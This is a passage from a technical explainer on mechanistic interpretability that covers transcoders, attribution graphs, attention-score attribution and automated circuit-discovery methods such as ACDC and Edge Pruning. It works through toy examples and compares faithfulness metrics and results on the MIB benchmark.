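A high score for an edge between two heads shows that something passes between them, but not what it is. Heads and neurons often have several unrelated functions, so a path through them can be hard to interpret even if its scores are accurate. Attribution graphs replace neurons with learned units that often represent a single recognisable concept, and a matrix formula adds up every path between two units. The graphs describe a substitute for the original model, so a path in a graph is only a hypothesis about the original until an intervention confirms it.

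### How a transcoder stands in for an MLP

One likely reason neurons mix functions is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Researchers try to recover the separate concepts by training a second network with far more units, called features, and penalising it for using many of them at once.

A sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce a set of activations, while a transcoder learns to imitate what an MLP does to its input, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains. Transcoders suit path tracing because they replace the MLP's tangle of neurons with separate features that a path can enter and leave. A transcoder works in three steps:

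1. Each feature has an encoder vector. Multiplying it by the residual stream gives one number, which measures how well the stream matches the feature.
2. If this number exceeds the feature's threshold, it becomes the feature's activation. Otherwise the activation is zero.
3. Each active feature writes its decoder vector, multiplied by its activation. The sum of these vectors approximates the MLP's output.

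Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed attribution graphs at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, building on earlier work by Dunefsky and colleagues. They use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

MLP output at layer ℓ ≈ Σ over ℓ′ ≤ ℓ of W_dec(ℓ′ → ℓ) × feature activations at layer ℓ′

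W_dec(ℓ′ → ℓ) contains the decoder vectors that features in layer ℓ′ use to write to layer ℓ. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, had 30 million, with an average of 235 active.

Cross-layer features also shorten the paths. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders with a separate set of features for each layer produced a path through seven "Copenhagen" features in a row. The cross-layer version merged them into features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but the original model may build up the signal in stages. In the longer graph, "Copenhagen" features activate a "Denmark" feature and the two groups then reinforce each other, which the shorter graph can't show. Path length therefore depends on the choice of transcoder, just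 as the number of paths depends on how one divides the model.

### A copy that is exact for one prompt

If we replace every MLP with its transcoder, small errors build up from layer to layer. With its largest transcoder, the 18-layer model made the same top prediction as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, because it included only prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence.

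To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model that corrects these errors. At each layer and position, they add an error node that supplies the difference between the MLP's actual output and the transcoder's approximation. They also freeze the attention patterns and the layer normalisation scaling factors. The local model then reproduces all the original activations and logits exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction, points out that the match holds only for that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it.

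Suppose that a transcoder for f1 in the running example outputs 0.25 at x = 1 instead of 0.3. The error node adds the missing 0.05, so y is 1.8, the correct value. If we change x to 0.6, f1 outputs zero. If the transcoder does too, the local model gives 0.95 instead of 0.9, because the error node still adds 0.05.

An exact match is therefore no evidence that the features work like the original MLPs. Even a transcoder that always output zero would match exactly, because the error nodes would supply the entire MLP output.

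### What one edge contains

The nodes of an attribution graph are the active features at each position, the token embeddings, the error nodes and the output logits. An edge measures the direct effect of one node on another. For an edge that starts at a feature:

edge from s to t = activation of s × sum of all linear routes from s to t

A linear route can pass through attention heads and residual connections, but not through another feature. Because the attention patterns are fixed, each step multiplies the signal by a constant matrix, as in the path expansion for attention-only models. A single edge can therefore combine a huge number of routes through heads. A backward pass from the target computes their sum without listing them, as long as it stops at the MLPs.

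In an attribution graph, direct effects are exactly linear for the recorded prompt, whereas edge attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the effect of a replacement. The edges into a feature, plus any constant term, add up to the feature's value before its threshold is applied. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path can't be traced back past one.

### The total over all paths

To measure how much one node influences another through every route, Ameisen and colleagues first take the absolute value of each edge. They then divide it by the total for all edges into the same node, so that the shares add up to 1. Let A be the matrix of these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. A contains the paths of one step, A² adds up those of two steps, and so on:

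B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

I is the identity matrix. The sum ends after a finite number of terms because all edges run forwards, so no path can visit a node twice.

If we leave f1 out of the running example, three nodes remain: x, f0 and y. At x = 1, y receives 1 directly and 0.5 from f0, for shares of 2/3 and 1/3. All of f0's input comes from x. The matrix A is:

| Target | From x | From f0 | From y |
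|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The only two-step path runs from x through f0 to y and has strength 1 × 1/3 = 1/3. This is the only nonzero entry in A², and A³ is zero. The total influence on y is therefore 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 for x and 1/3 for f0. The formula (I − A)⁻¹ − I gives the same values.

With f1 back in the network, two-thirds of its input comes from x and one-third from f0. It contributes 0.3 of y's 1.8, or one-sixth. The four paths have strengths of 0.556, 0.278, 0.111 and 0.056, which add up to 1. Multiplying them by 1.8 gives 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the same values that Unpack produces, because both methods divide f1's contribution in proportion to its inputs.

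### Pruning, and routes that cancel

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their total influence on the output and keep the top nodes that together account for a chosen share of that influence, 80% by default. They then recalculate the influence and score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the input to its target node by that node's influence. They keep the top edges that together account for 98% of the total score.

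In the running example, the total influences are 1 for x, 0.333 for f0 and 0.167 for f1. Together, x and f0 account for 89% of the sum, so a threshold of 90% would remove f1 and both paths through it.

The default settings typically reduce the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and edges by a factor of 500. For one prompt about an acronym, a threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, 80% left 55 and 70% left 27. Ameisen and colleagues chose the default by hand to keep the graphs readable and describe it as arbitrary.

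Taking absolute values loses information when paths cancel. Suppose that f1 is absent and f0 writes −x instead of 0.5x. The direct path adds x to y and the path through f0 subtracts x, so y is always zero. Each edge into y still has a share of 1/2, so the total influence of x is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, the same as before, even though changing x no longer affects y.

Using absolute values helps researchers find opposing mechanisms. When two routes cancel, their signed sum is zero, and pruning based on that sum might remove both. But total influence measures how much activity runs from a node to the output, so researchers have to check the signs of the edges, or intervene, to find the net effect.

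### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The model could find the state first, or it could have memorised a connection between the two cities. After grouping similar features by hand, the researchers found routes of both kinds:

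| Route | Apparent role |
|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas → say Austin → output | Identifies the state, then its capital |
| Capital → say a capital → say Austin → output | Makes the answer a capital city |
| Texas → output | Raises the score of "Austin" directly |
| Dallas → say Austin → output | Skips the state |

A label such as "say Austin" means that the features raise the score of that word.

To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed one group of features at a time in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected the "say a capital" group, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" group, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

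They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas. This is good evidence that the answer can depend on the intermediate state, because the memorised connection alone would still have favoured Austin. It doesn't show how much each route normally contributes, since the researchers chose the strength of the intervention. Replacing Texas with a place that isn't a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention.

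### How well the graphs match the model

In these interventions, Ameisen and colleagues change what a feature writes over a range of layers, hold the MLP outputs in that range at the changed values, and let the rest of the model respond with its attention patterns frozen. The arithmetic of this setup almost guarantees the direct effect of one feature on another. If the graph contains the path A → B → C, suppressing A will weaken B whether or not the original model works that way, so the informative results are the effects on C and on the output.

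The graphs partly predicted the effects of ablation. Over 20 prompts, one feature's total influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect that ablating the first had on the second. Total influence also predicted a feature's effect on the output better than its direct edge to the output did, which suggests that the longer paths contain useful information.

Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged further in later layers. The responses diverged even more in size than in direction. A long path in the graph therefore needs more checking than a short one.

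The case studies were less strict. The researchers often changed whole groups of features and reported the range of layers with the largest effect. Setting features to zero often wasn't enough to change the output, so they had to push them to negative multiples of their original values. The researchers suggest that the chosen features capture only part of each mechanism.

Two scores measure how much of a graph the error nodes leave unexplained. The replacement score is the share of total influence on the output that begins at the prompt's tokens and travels through features, rather than beginning at error nodes. The completeness score looks at each node's direct inputs, gives more weight to influential nodes, and measures the share that doesn't come from errors. The graphs for one prompt, which the model completes with "telephone", had these scores:

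| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The replacement score is lower because errors can enter at every step. If each node receives 80% of its input from tokens and features, 64% of the influence remains after two steps and 41% after four. The shorter paths of a cross-layer transcoder therefore raise its replacement score even when its completeness is almost the same. The higher score is not evidence about whether the shorter paths exist in the original model.

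Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present selected successes, and say that even in these, the mechanisms they describe are a small fraction of what the model does. One failure involved a malware request written in scrambled letters. Almost everything at the scrambled words was error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the features behind the model's refusal.

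A path's absence from the graph is also only weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku writing rhyming couplets and found features for the planned rhyme in only about half of the poems. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder has no features for some of the words. The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a model's answer may depend on having suppressed one. In the running example, f1 would not appear in the graph at x = 0.6.

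Other researchers can now build these graphs for open models. The library *circuit-tracer* computes the edges and lets users intervene on features. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), participants in the company's fellowship programme led the project, working with Decode Research. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides tools for training cross-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this training takes about 210 hours on an H100 processor for a model with 2 billion parameters and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion.

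*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* applies the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, a model that accepts images, and relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from the graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries to reduce this manual work by grouping related features automatically. These studies show that the method can be applied to other models, but they also freeze the attention patterns, so they share the method's largest gap.

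### Why a head looked where it did

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original attribution graph shows a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, which reveals only that the model copied the name. Because the graph takes the attention pattern as given, it doesn't show how the model found the right word to copy.

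Kamath and colleagues address this gap by dividing attention scores among features. If we write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, a head's match score becomes a sum over pairs:

score = Σ over i and j of a_i × a_j × (v_i · W_QK v_j) + terms for biases and errors

Here i indexes the features at the attending position, and j indexes those at the position it may attend to. The a's are the features' activations, the v's are their vectors, and W_QK combines the head's query and key weights. If two features have activations of 2 and 3 and the head's weights give the pair a value of 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the attention score.

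The researchers also need to know which heads carried an edge. The number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each attention route then passes through a single head, so they can list each head's contribution separately. However, an edge can now pass through an original MLP, which makes the attribution nonlinear again.

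In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads seem to attend both to any name and specifically to the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features in the keys of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

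An edge adds up the contributions of different attention heads, so it can hide which heads carry the information. For example, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Features at the word "banana" feed both answers, and the differences between these features don't explain which answer the model gives. One set of heads carries the information by attending to "banana" when the colour fits, and a different set does this when the colour doesn't fit. Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the queries of these heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

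The method explains individual attention scores, but not how the scores together determine where a head attends. A head may attend to one token because the others scored low, and researchers still have to find the important low scores by hand. Error nodes can also stop them from tracing a computation further back. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues found that heads attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, but error nodes hid most of how the model had computed that feature.

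A mechanism found on one prompt may also be part of something broader. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined the multiple-choice head on ordinary text, and none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to find whatever content the model has marked as relevant to what comes next. Another head connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776. The feature pairs suggested that it does this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tested each year, it attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

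The word at a position can also be a misleading guide to the information stored there. In a text about Zambia, a head at "Ivory" (from "Ivory Coast") attended to an unrelated "a" because an earlier head had written Zambia features there, and the later head responds to places that don't belong together. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. A graph with frozen attention could show what information the head moved from "a", but not that the Zambia features caused the head to attend to it.

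Replacing whole attention layers with interpretable features, as transcoders do for MLPs, would be simpler. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained features that can each be spread across several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, which suggests that some mechanisms involve several heads. These features reuse the original attention patterns, so they don't explain how those patterns arise. A separate attempt to rebuild the patterns from simple pairs of query and key features did not match them closely with a reasonable number of active features.

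*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* looks instead for small sets of directions in which queries and keys align to produce high attention scores. In large language models, it found such directions for categories of meaning and for information that links items in a text. Luger and colleagues still consider replacing a full attention layer an unsolved problem, partly because a single head can perform several unrelated functions and partly because even one function may need too many dimensions to interpret easily.

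## Searching for a subgraph that is enough, and testing it

Attribution methods score each edge separately, but researchers often want a circuit, a set of edges that can produce a behaviour together. To test a candidate, they replace what every other edge carries with values from a counterfactual prompt and check whether the output stays close to the full model's. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, which can form 2^32,491 subsets. That is too many to test, so researchers usually remove edges one at a time, keep the edges with the highest scores, or train a mask that selects them. A circuit that passes the test may not be the only one that would, and it can still contain many paths that the model doesn't use.

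### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues automated a procedure that researchers had been following by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompts and save what every edge carries.
2. At the current node, replace what one incoming edge carries with its saved value.
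3. Measure the KL divergence between the predictions of the full model and those of the reduced graph. If the replacement raised it by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move back to the next node.

In the running example, we can use the distance from the original y = 1.8 in place of the KL divergence, with τ = 0.4. Removing the edge f1 → y lowers y to 1.5. This increases the distance by 0.3, which is less than τ, so the edge stays out. Removing f0 → y would add another 0.5 and removing x → y another 1, so both stay in. The output of f1 no longer reaches y, so ACDC can also remove f1's two incoming edges without changing y. The edge x → f0 stays, because without it f0 would output 0. The circuit has three of the six edges and gives y = 1.5. With τ = 0.2, ACDC would keep all six.

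On the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small predicts the year a war ended, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges (0.2%). Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the circuit contained all five component types in their explanation.

The order of the tests can affect the result. If two heads duplicate each other, ACDC removes whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. Conmy and colleagues found one task where the order changed their results. Small increases in divergence can also add up, since a thousand removals that each add just under 0.001 could raise it by almost 1.

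ACDC also tends to miss components that work against the behaviour. When it used the logit difference on the Mary-and-John task, it didn't recover the Negative Name Mover Heads. With KL divergence, it recovered them only at very small thresholds.

### Keeping the highest-scoring edges

ACDC runs the model at least once per edge, while edge attribution patching scores every edge in only three passes. A researcher can then keep the highest-scoring edges, such as the top 1%, and ablate the rest.

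However, the highest-scoring edges don't always make a working circuit. In the running example, the three edges that leave x have the highest gradient scores, 1.0 each. If we keep only those three, x reaches f0 and f1, but no edge carries their outputs to y. This circuit gives y = 1, while the three edges that ACDC selected give 1.5. Ranking the edges by their actual patching effects would select the same three as ACDC.

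Some researchers avoid dead ends by building the circuit with a greedy search instead of taking the highest-scoring edges. But any method that scores edges separately can miss edges that help only in combination. In the running example, adding the edges around f1 to ACDC's circuit doesn't improve it until all three are present, when y rises from 1.5 to 1.8.

### Training a mask over the edges

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, treat the choice of edges as a training problem. Each edge from node j to node i gets a mask z between 0 and 1, which blends its original and counterfactual values:

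input to i = Σ over j of [z × (output of j) + (1 − z) × (counterfactual output of j)]

Edge Pruning keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a mask on each edge. Gradient descent lowers the KL divergence from the full model, while a penalty pushes the number of active edges towards a target. After training, the program rounds every mask to 0 or 1. Bhaskar and colleagues also added a mask for each node, because training with edge masks alone had trouble reaching very small circuits.

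The method needs more memory than ordinary pruning because each node receives a different combination of the earlier outputs, and the program has to store each combination separately.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three approaches on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. Each method kept about 3.4% of the edges, or roughly 1,100, and ran on one H100 processor:

| Method | Time, 200 prompts | KL divergence | Time, 100,000 prompts | KL divergence |
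|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 hours | 0.92 | | |
| Edge attribution patching | 21 seconds | 3.47 | 3.4 hours | 3.78 |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 0.25 | 51 minutes | 0.20 |

Picking one of the two names at random would give a divergence of about 0.69. Edge Pruning takes nearly the same time in both cases because the researchers fixed the number of training steps. The researchers who made the comparison also developed Edge Pruning, which trains directly on the measure in the table. ACDC uses the same measure to decide which edges to remove, so the choice of measure alone can't explain ACDC's higher divergence.

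They then applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, which has about 3.9 million edges. The model had to evaluate expressions such as "(True and False) or True", either from an instruction or after three worked examples. The circuit had 1,041 edges for the instruction prompts and 1,464 for the worked examples, both less than 0.04% of the total. Each search took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs.

| Prompt | Full model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy | Same answer as the full model |
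|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 82.00% | 79.25% | 90.00% |
| Worked examples | 89.25% | 87.25% | 91.25% |

The circuits match the model less closely than their accuracy suggests. On the instruction prompts, the circuit was only 2.75 points less accurate than the model but gave a different answer from it on one prompt in ten. The circuits shared 653 edges, which suggests that the model uses much of the same mechanism in both cases. Those shared edges alone reached 72.5% accuracy on the instruction prompts.

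Training a mask can also produce a circuit where there should be none. Conmy and colleagues tested an older mask method, Subnetwork Probing, on models whose weights they had reset. It could partly match these models, especially with zero ablation, though it matched the trained models much better. ACDC was less prone to matching the reset models.

### Circuits with separate token positions

Most automatic searches add up an edge's scores across all token positions, so positive and negative scores can cancel. The sum can also rank an edge with a small effect everywhere above one with a large effect at a single position. For example, an edge that scores 2 at each of eight positions totals 16 and outranks an edge that scores 10 at only one position. Haklay and colleagues measured the second problem on the Mary-and-John task by ranking edges by their total score and by their largest score at any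 position. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.5% between the two rankings, compared with 3.6% between different samples of prompts.

A circuit that doesn't distinguish token positions can also include paths that no information follows from start to end. Suppose the edge from A to B matters only at the third token and the edge from B to C only at the seventh. The combined circuit contains the path A → B → C, even if no information travels from A through B to C.

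Haklay and colleagues' version of edge attribution patching gives each edge a separate score at every position. It also scores the edges by which a head at one position reads from another. For each key, query or value, the method recomputes the head's output with that one input replaced:

edge score = (head's new output − original output) · (gradient of the metric at the head's output)

Because the method recomputes the attention weights exactly, it avoids the errors that saturated attention causes in ordinary gradient scores.

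Prompts of different lengths create another difficulty, because the fifth token of one prompt may have a different role from the fifth token of another. Haklay and colleagues align them with a schema, which divides every prompt into the same sequence of labelled spans. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another could both fill the span "subject". The method then works in four steps:

1. Score every edge between individual tokens.
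2. Add up the scores of all edges that connect the same components in the same two spans, and average over the prompts.
3. Choose a circuit whose positions are spans.
4. For each test prompt, turn the spans back into tokens and ablate every edge outside the circuit.

A language model can write the schema. Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet propose three versions from different samples of prompts and merge them. They also told it which tokens most influenced the model under study, as measured by gradients. With this information, the automatic schemas led to circuits about as faithful as those from human-written schemas, and sometimes more so.

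On the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, circuits that specify positions matched the faithfulness of ordinary circuits with "orders-of-magnitude fewer edges". They could also be much smaller than ordinary circuits and still agree with the full model's top prediction on the Mary-and-John task, in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, and on a test of gender bias in Llama-3-8B. Some of this gain is expected because an ordinary circuit has to include each edge at every position, even if the model needs it at only one.

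The alignment requires every prompt to contain the same spans in the same order. Adding up scores within a span can also bring back the cancellation the method is meant to avoid, so a long span that covers several roles could hide an important edge.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let m(C) be the metric when only circuit C keeps its original values, m(N) the metric for the full network, and m(∅) the metric with everything ablated. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define faithfulness as the share of the difference that the circuit recovers:

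faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

ACDC's three-edge circuit in the running example has a faithfulness of 1.5/1.8, or 83%. A value above 100% means the circuit produces the behaviour more strongly than the full model, which can happen if it leaves out components that oppose the behaviour.

Faithfulness can't detect a missing backup. Suppose f1 is the backup from the section on ablation, with f1(z) = max(0, 1.4 − z), and we ablate by setting outputs to zero. At x = 1, f1 outputs 0, so a circuit without it gives y = 1.5, the same as the full network. If we remove f0 from both, the full network gives 1.4 and the circuit gives 1.

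Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion covers this case. The circuit should behave like the full model even after the same parts K are missing from both:

|m(C without K) − m(N without K)| should be small for every set K of parts of C

In the example, the gap is 0.4 when K contains f0, so the circuit is faithful but incomplete.

The full model is always faithful and complete, so researchers also want the circuit to be minimal. Under Wang and colleagues' criterion, every part v must make a difference in at least one situation:

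|m(C without K and v) − m(C without K)| should be large for some set K of other parts of C

This criterion allows the backup to remain in the circuit. Removing f1 alone changes nothing, but removing it after f0 lowers y by 0.4.

Researchers can rarely test completeness fully. Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so they could check only some. Many later studies report only faithfulness and circuit size.

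### How the test affects the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. The studies differed in the size of the units they ablated, the replacement values and the token positions. They also differed in whether they ablated nodes, edges or paths, whether they removed the original signal or restored it, and whether they changed the circuit or everything outside it.

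Node and edge tests can give different results for the same circuit. Suppose a circuit in the running example leaves out only the edge from f0 to y. Every node is still in the circuit, so a node test ablates nothing and gives a faithfulness of 100%. An edge test removes f0's direct contribution to y, which leaves y = 1.3 and a faithfulness of 72%.

In Wang and colleagues' Mary-and-John circuit, by contrast, ablating edges gave substantially higher scores than ablating nodes. The original test, which ablated nodes at specific positions, gave 87%, while Miller and colleagues' edge ablations gave a median well over 100%. They consider the edge test the best match for Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, which is about connections between heads. Scores were lower when they ablated at every position, and also when they replaced nodes with values from single prompts rather than averages.

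Even the order of averaging and dividing affects a circuit's score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so dividing one average by the other gives 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. When Miller and colleagues calculated the percentages first, the circuit's score was substantially higher.

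Scores also varied widely between individual prompts. In some tests, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. Such extremes can occur when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. If it is 0.001 and the circuit's is 0.3, the score is 30,000%. But the wide spread in the middle half means the circuit often fails to match the model on ordinary prompts as well.

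These choices can also determine which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a small transformer compiled from a program that calculates the proportion of x's in the text so far. One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. This edge can be left out of the circuit if the test replaces values with those from another prompt, but it must be included if the test sets values to zero, because the model then loses the positions.

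Conmy and colleagues had counted this edge as part of the correct circuit, although their searches used values from other prompts. ACDC and two other methods therefore appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit to match the ablation method, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

They recommend testing edge circuits by ablating edges, and testing circuits defined at specific token positions by ablating at those positions. The choice of replacement value depends on the research question. On the Mary-and-John task, zero ablation suits a study of both how the model decides that a name comes next and how it chooses the right name, while mean ablation suits a study of only the second.

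### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Even with a fixed test, a search can find several circuits that pass it. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning 12 times on each of three tasks in GPT-2 small, changing only the random starting point. The circuits had almost the same size and KL divergence every time, but their edges differed. For most pairs of circuits, 50% to 70% of the edges that appeared in either circuit appeared in both. If the two circuits are the same size, this means that 18% to 33% of each circuit's edges were missing from the other.

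Some of these edges could be interchangeable, as when two heads supply the same name. Others may contribute so little that it hardly matters which the search keeps. We can't distinguish these explanations from the overlap alone, but either way, an edge's absence from one circuit is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

Another test by Bhaskar and colleagues supports the search's choice of edges. They removed single edges from a circuit and from the full model and compared the damage. Edges that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit, and the two effects were almost linearly related. But some edges mattered slightly to the circuit and not at all to the model, perhaps because the circuit lacked the model's backups. The researchers therefore advise checking any conclusion from a circuit on the full model.

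Circuits may also differ between prompts. To study their consistency, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds a separate circuit for each prompt and uses a threshold for agreement between prompts to define the circuit for the whole task. It covers six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer. Researchers who need a known circuit can train a model to follow a given program while keeping its weights more like those of an ordinary model. Only 8 of the 30 candidate programs produced models that passed the paper's checks.

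### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Because circuit studies use such different tests, it is hard to tell whether a new search method is better than an old one. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare methods on the same prompts, counterfactuals and metrics. Its circuit track has four tasks:

- the Mary-and-John task
- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits
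- multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, with the answer in the prompt
- school science questions from a dataset called ARC, in an easy and a hard set

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion), although not every model can do every task. MIB also includes a small model with a known circuit.

Mueller and colleagues evaluate each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit with a share k of the edges, the two metrics are:

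CPR = area under f(k), from k = 0 to 1

CMD = area between f(k) and 1, from k = 0 to 1

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards circuits that do the task well, even if they do it better than the full model. The circuit-model distance (CMD) rewards circuits that match the full model, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. The table gives some of the CMD results:

| Method | Mary-and-John, GPT-2 | Mary-and-John, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | Hard science, Llama |
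|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Patching every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching of whole nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
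| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | |

Averaged over all the tasks, EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on both metrics. Node circuits did poorly, probably because including one node means including all its outgoing edges. Information flow routes, which don't use a counterfactual, usually beat random scores but not the gradient methods.

Patching every edge did surprisingly badly on Qwen, given that the gradient methods only approximate it. Because exact patching is slow, Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer prompts, which may explain part of the result. It also measures each edge separately, and those effects may not predict what happens when thousands of edges are missing at once. The learned mask accounts for many edges together, but it wasn't the best method either.

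CMD gives little weight to small circuits. Half of its area comes from circuits with more than half the edges, and only 1% from circuits with less than 1% of the edges. A method whose circuits fail completely below 3% of the edges and work perfectly above that would score about 0.03. This may be why edge attribution patching does well here on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2, although Bhaskar and colleagues, who used a different metric, KL divergence, found that it did badly with 3.4% of the edges. For a researcher who wants a circuit small enough to understand, faithfulness at that size is more useful than either area.

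CPR has a different weakness. EAP-IG with blended inputs had a CPR of 3.20 on the Mary-and-John task in Gemma-2, so on average its circuits favoured the right answer about three times as strongly as the full model did. Such a circuit can show which components support the answer, but it describes the model's overall behaviour poorly. The same method's CMD of 0.04 must come from a different selection of edges, because circuits with an average faithfulness of 3.20 would have a CMD of at least 2.2.

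### Later submissions and new methods

Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track of a 2025 competition on MIB. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that the most successful methods combined or filtered existing scores.

*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes a team that combined methods because it thought each was biased towards different components. The team averaged the scores of three gradient methods with those of Edge Pruning, which had started from gradient scores. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2, the combination reached a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. Both had a CMD of 0.03.

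Another team noticed that an edge's score could be positive on some prompts and negative on others. They recalculated the scores on many random samples of the training prompts and removed edges whose sign wasn't stable across samples. Together with a better procedure for choosing the final edges, this gave some of the lowest CMD scores, including 0.01 on the Mary-and-John task in Qwen. But the combined method scored 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama, where plain edge attribution patching had scored 0.09.

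Researchers continued to develop search methods in 2026. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses MIB's two metrics to compare a new method with EAP and EAP-IG in four models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) proposes a search that accounts for interactions between components, unlike methods that score each edge separately. The toolkit *CircuitKIT* includes thirteen search algorithms and six diagnostic tests, so researchers can apply several tests to the same circuit.

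### A small set of edges can contain many paths

A circuit with few edges is not necessarily a short list of paths. Suppose a circuit has four layers with three nodes each, and every node connects to all the nodes in the next layer. With three edges from the input and three to the output, it has 33 edges. A path can pass through any of the three nodes in each layer:

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 paths

If paths could also skip layers, as the residual stream allows, there would be 4^4 = 256 paths and 79 edges.

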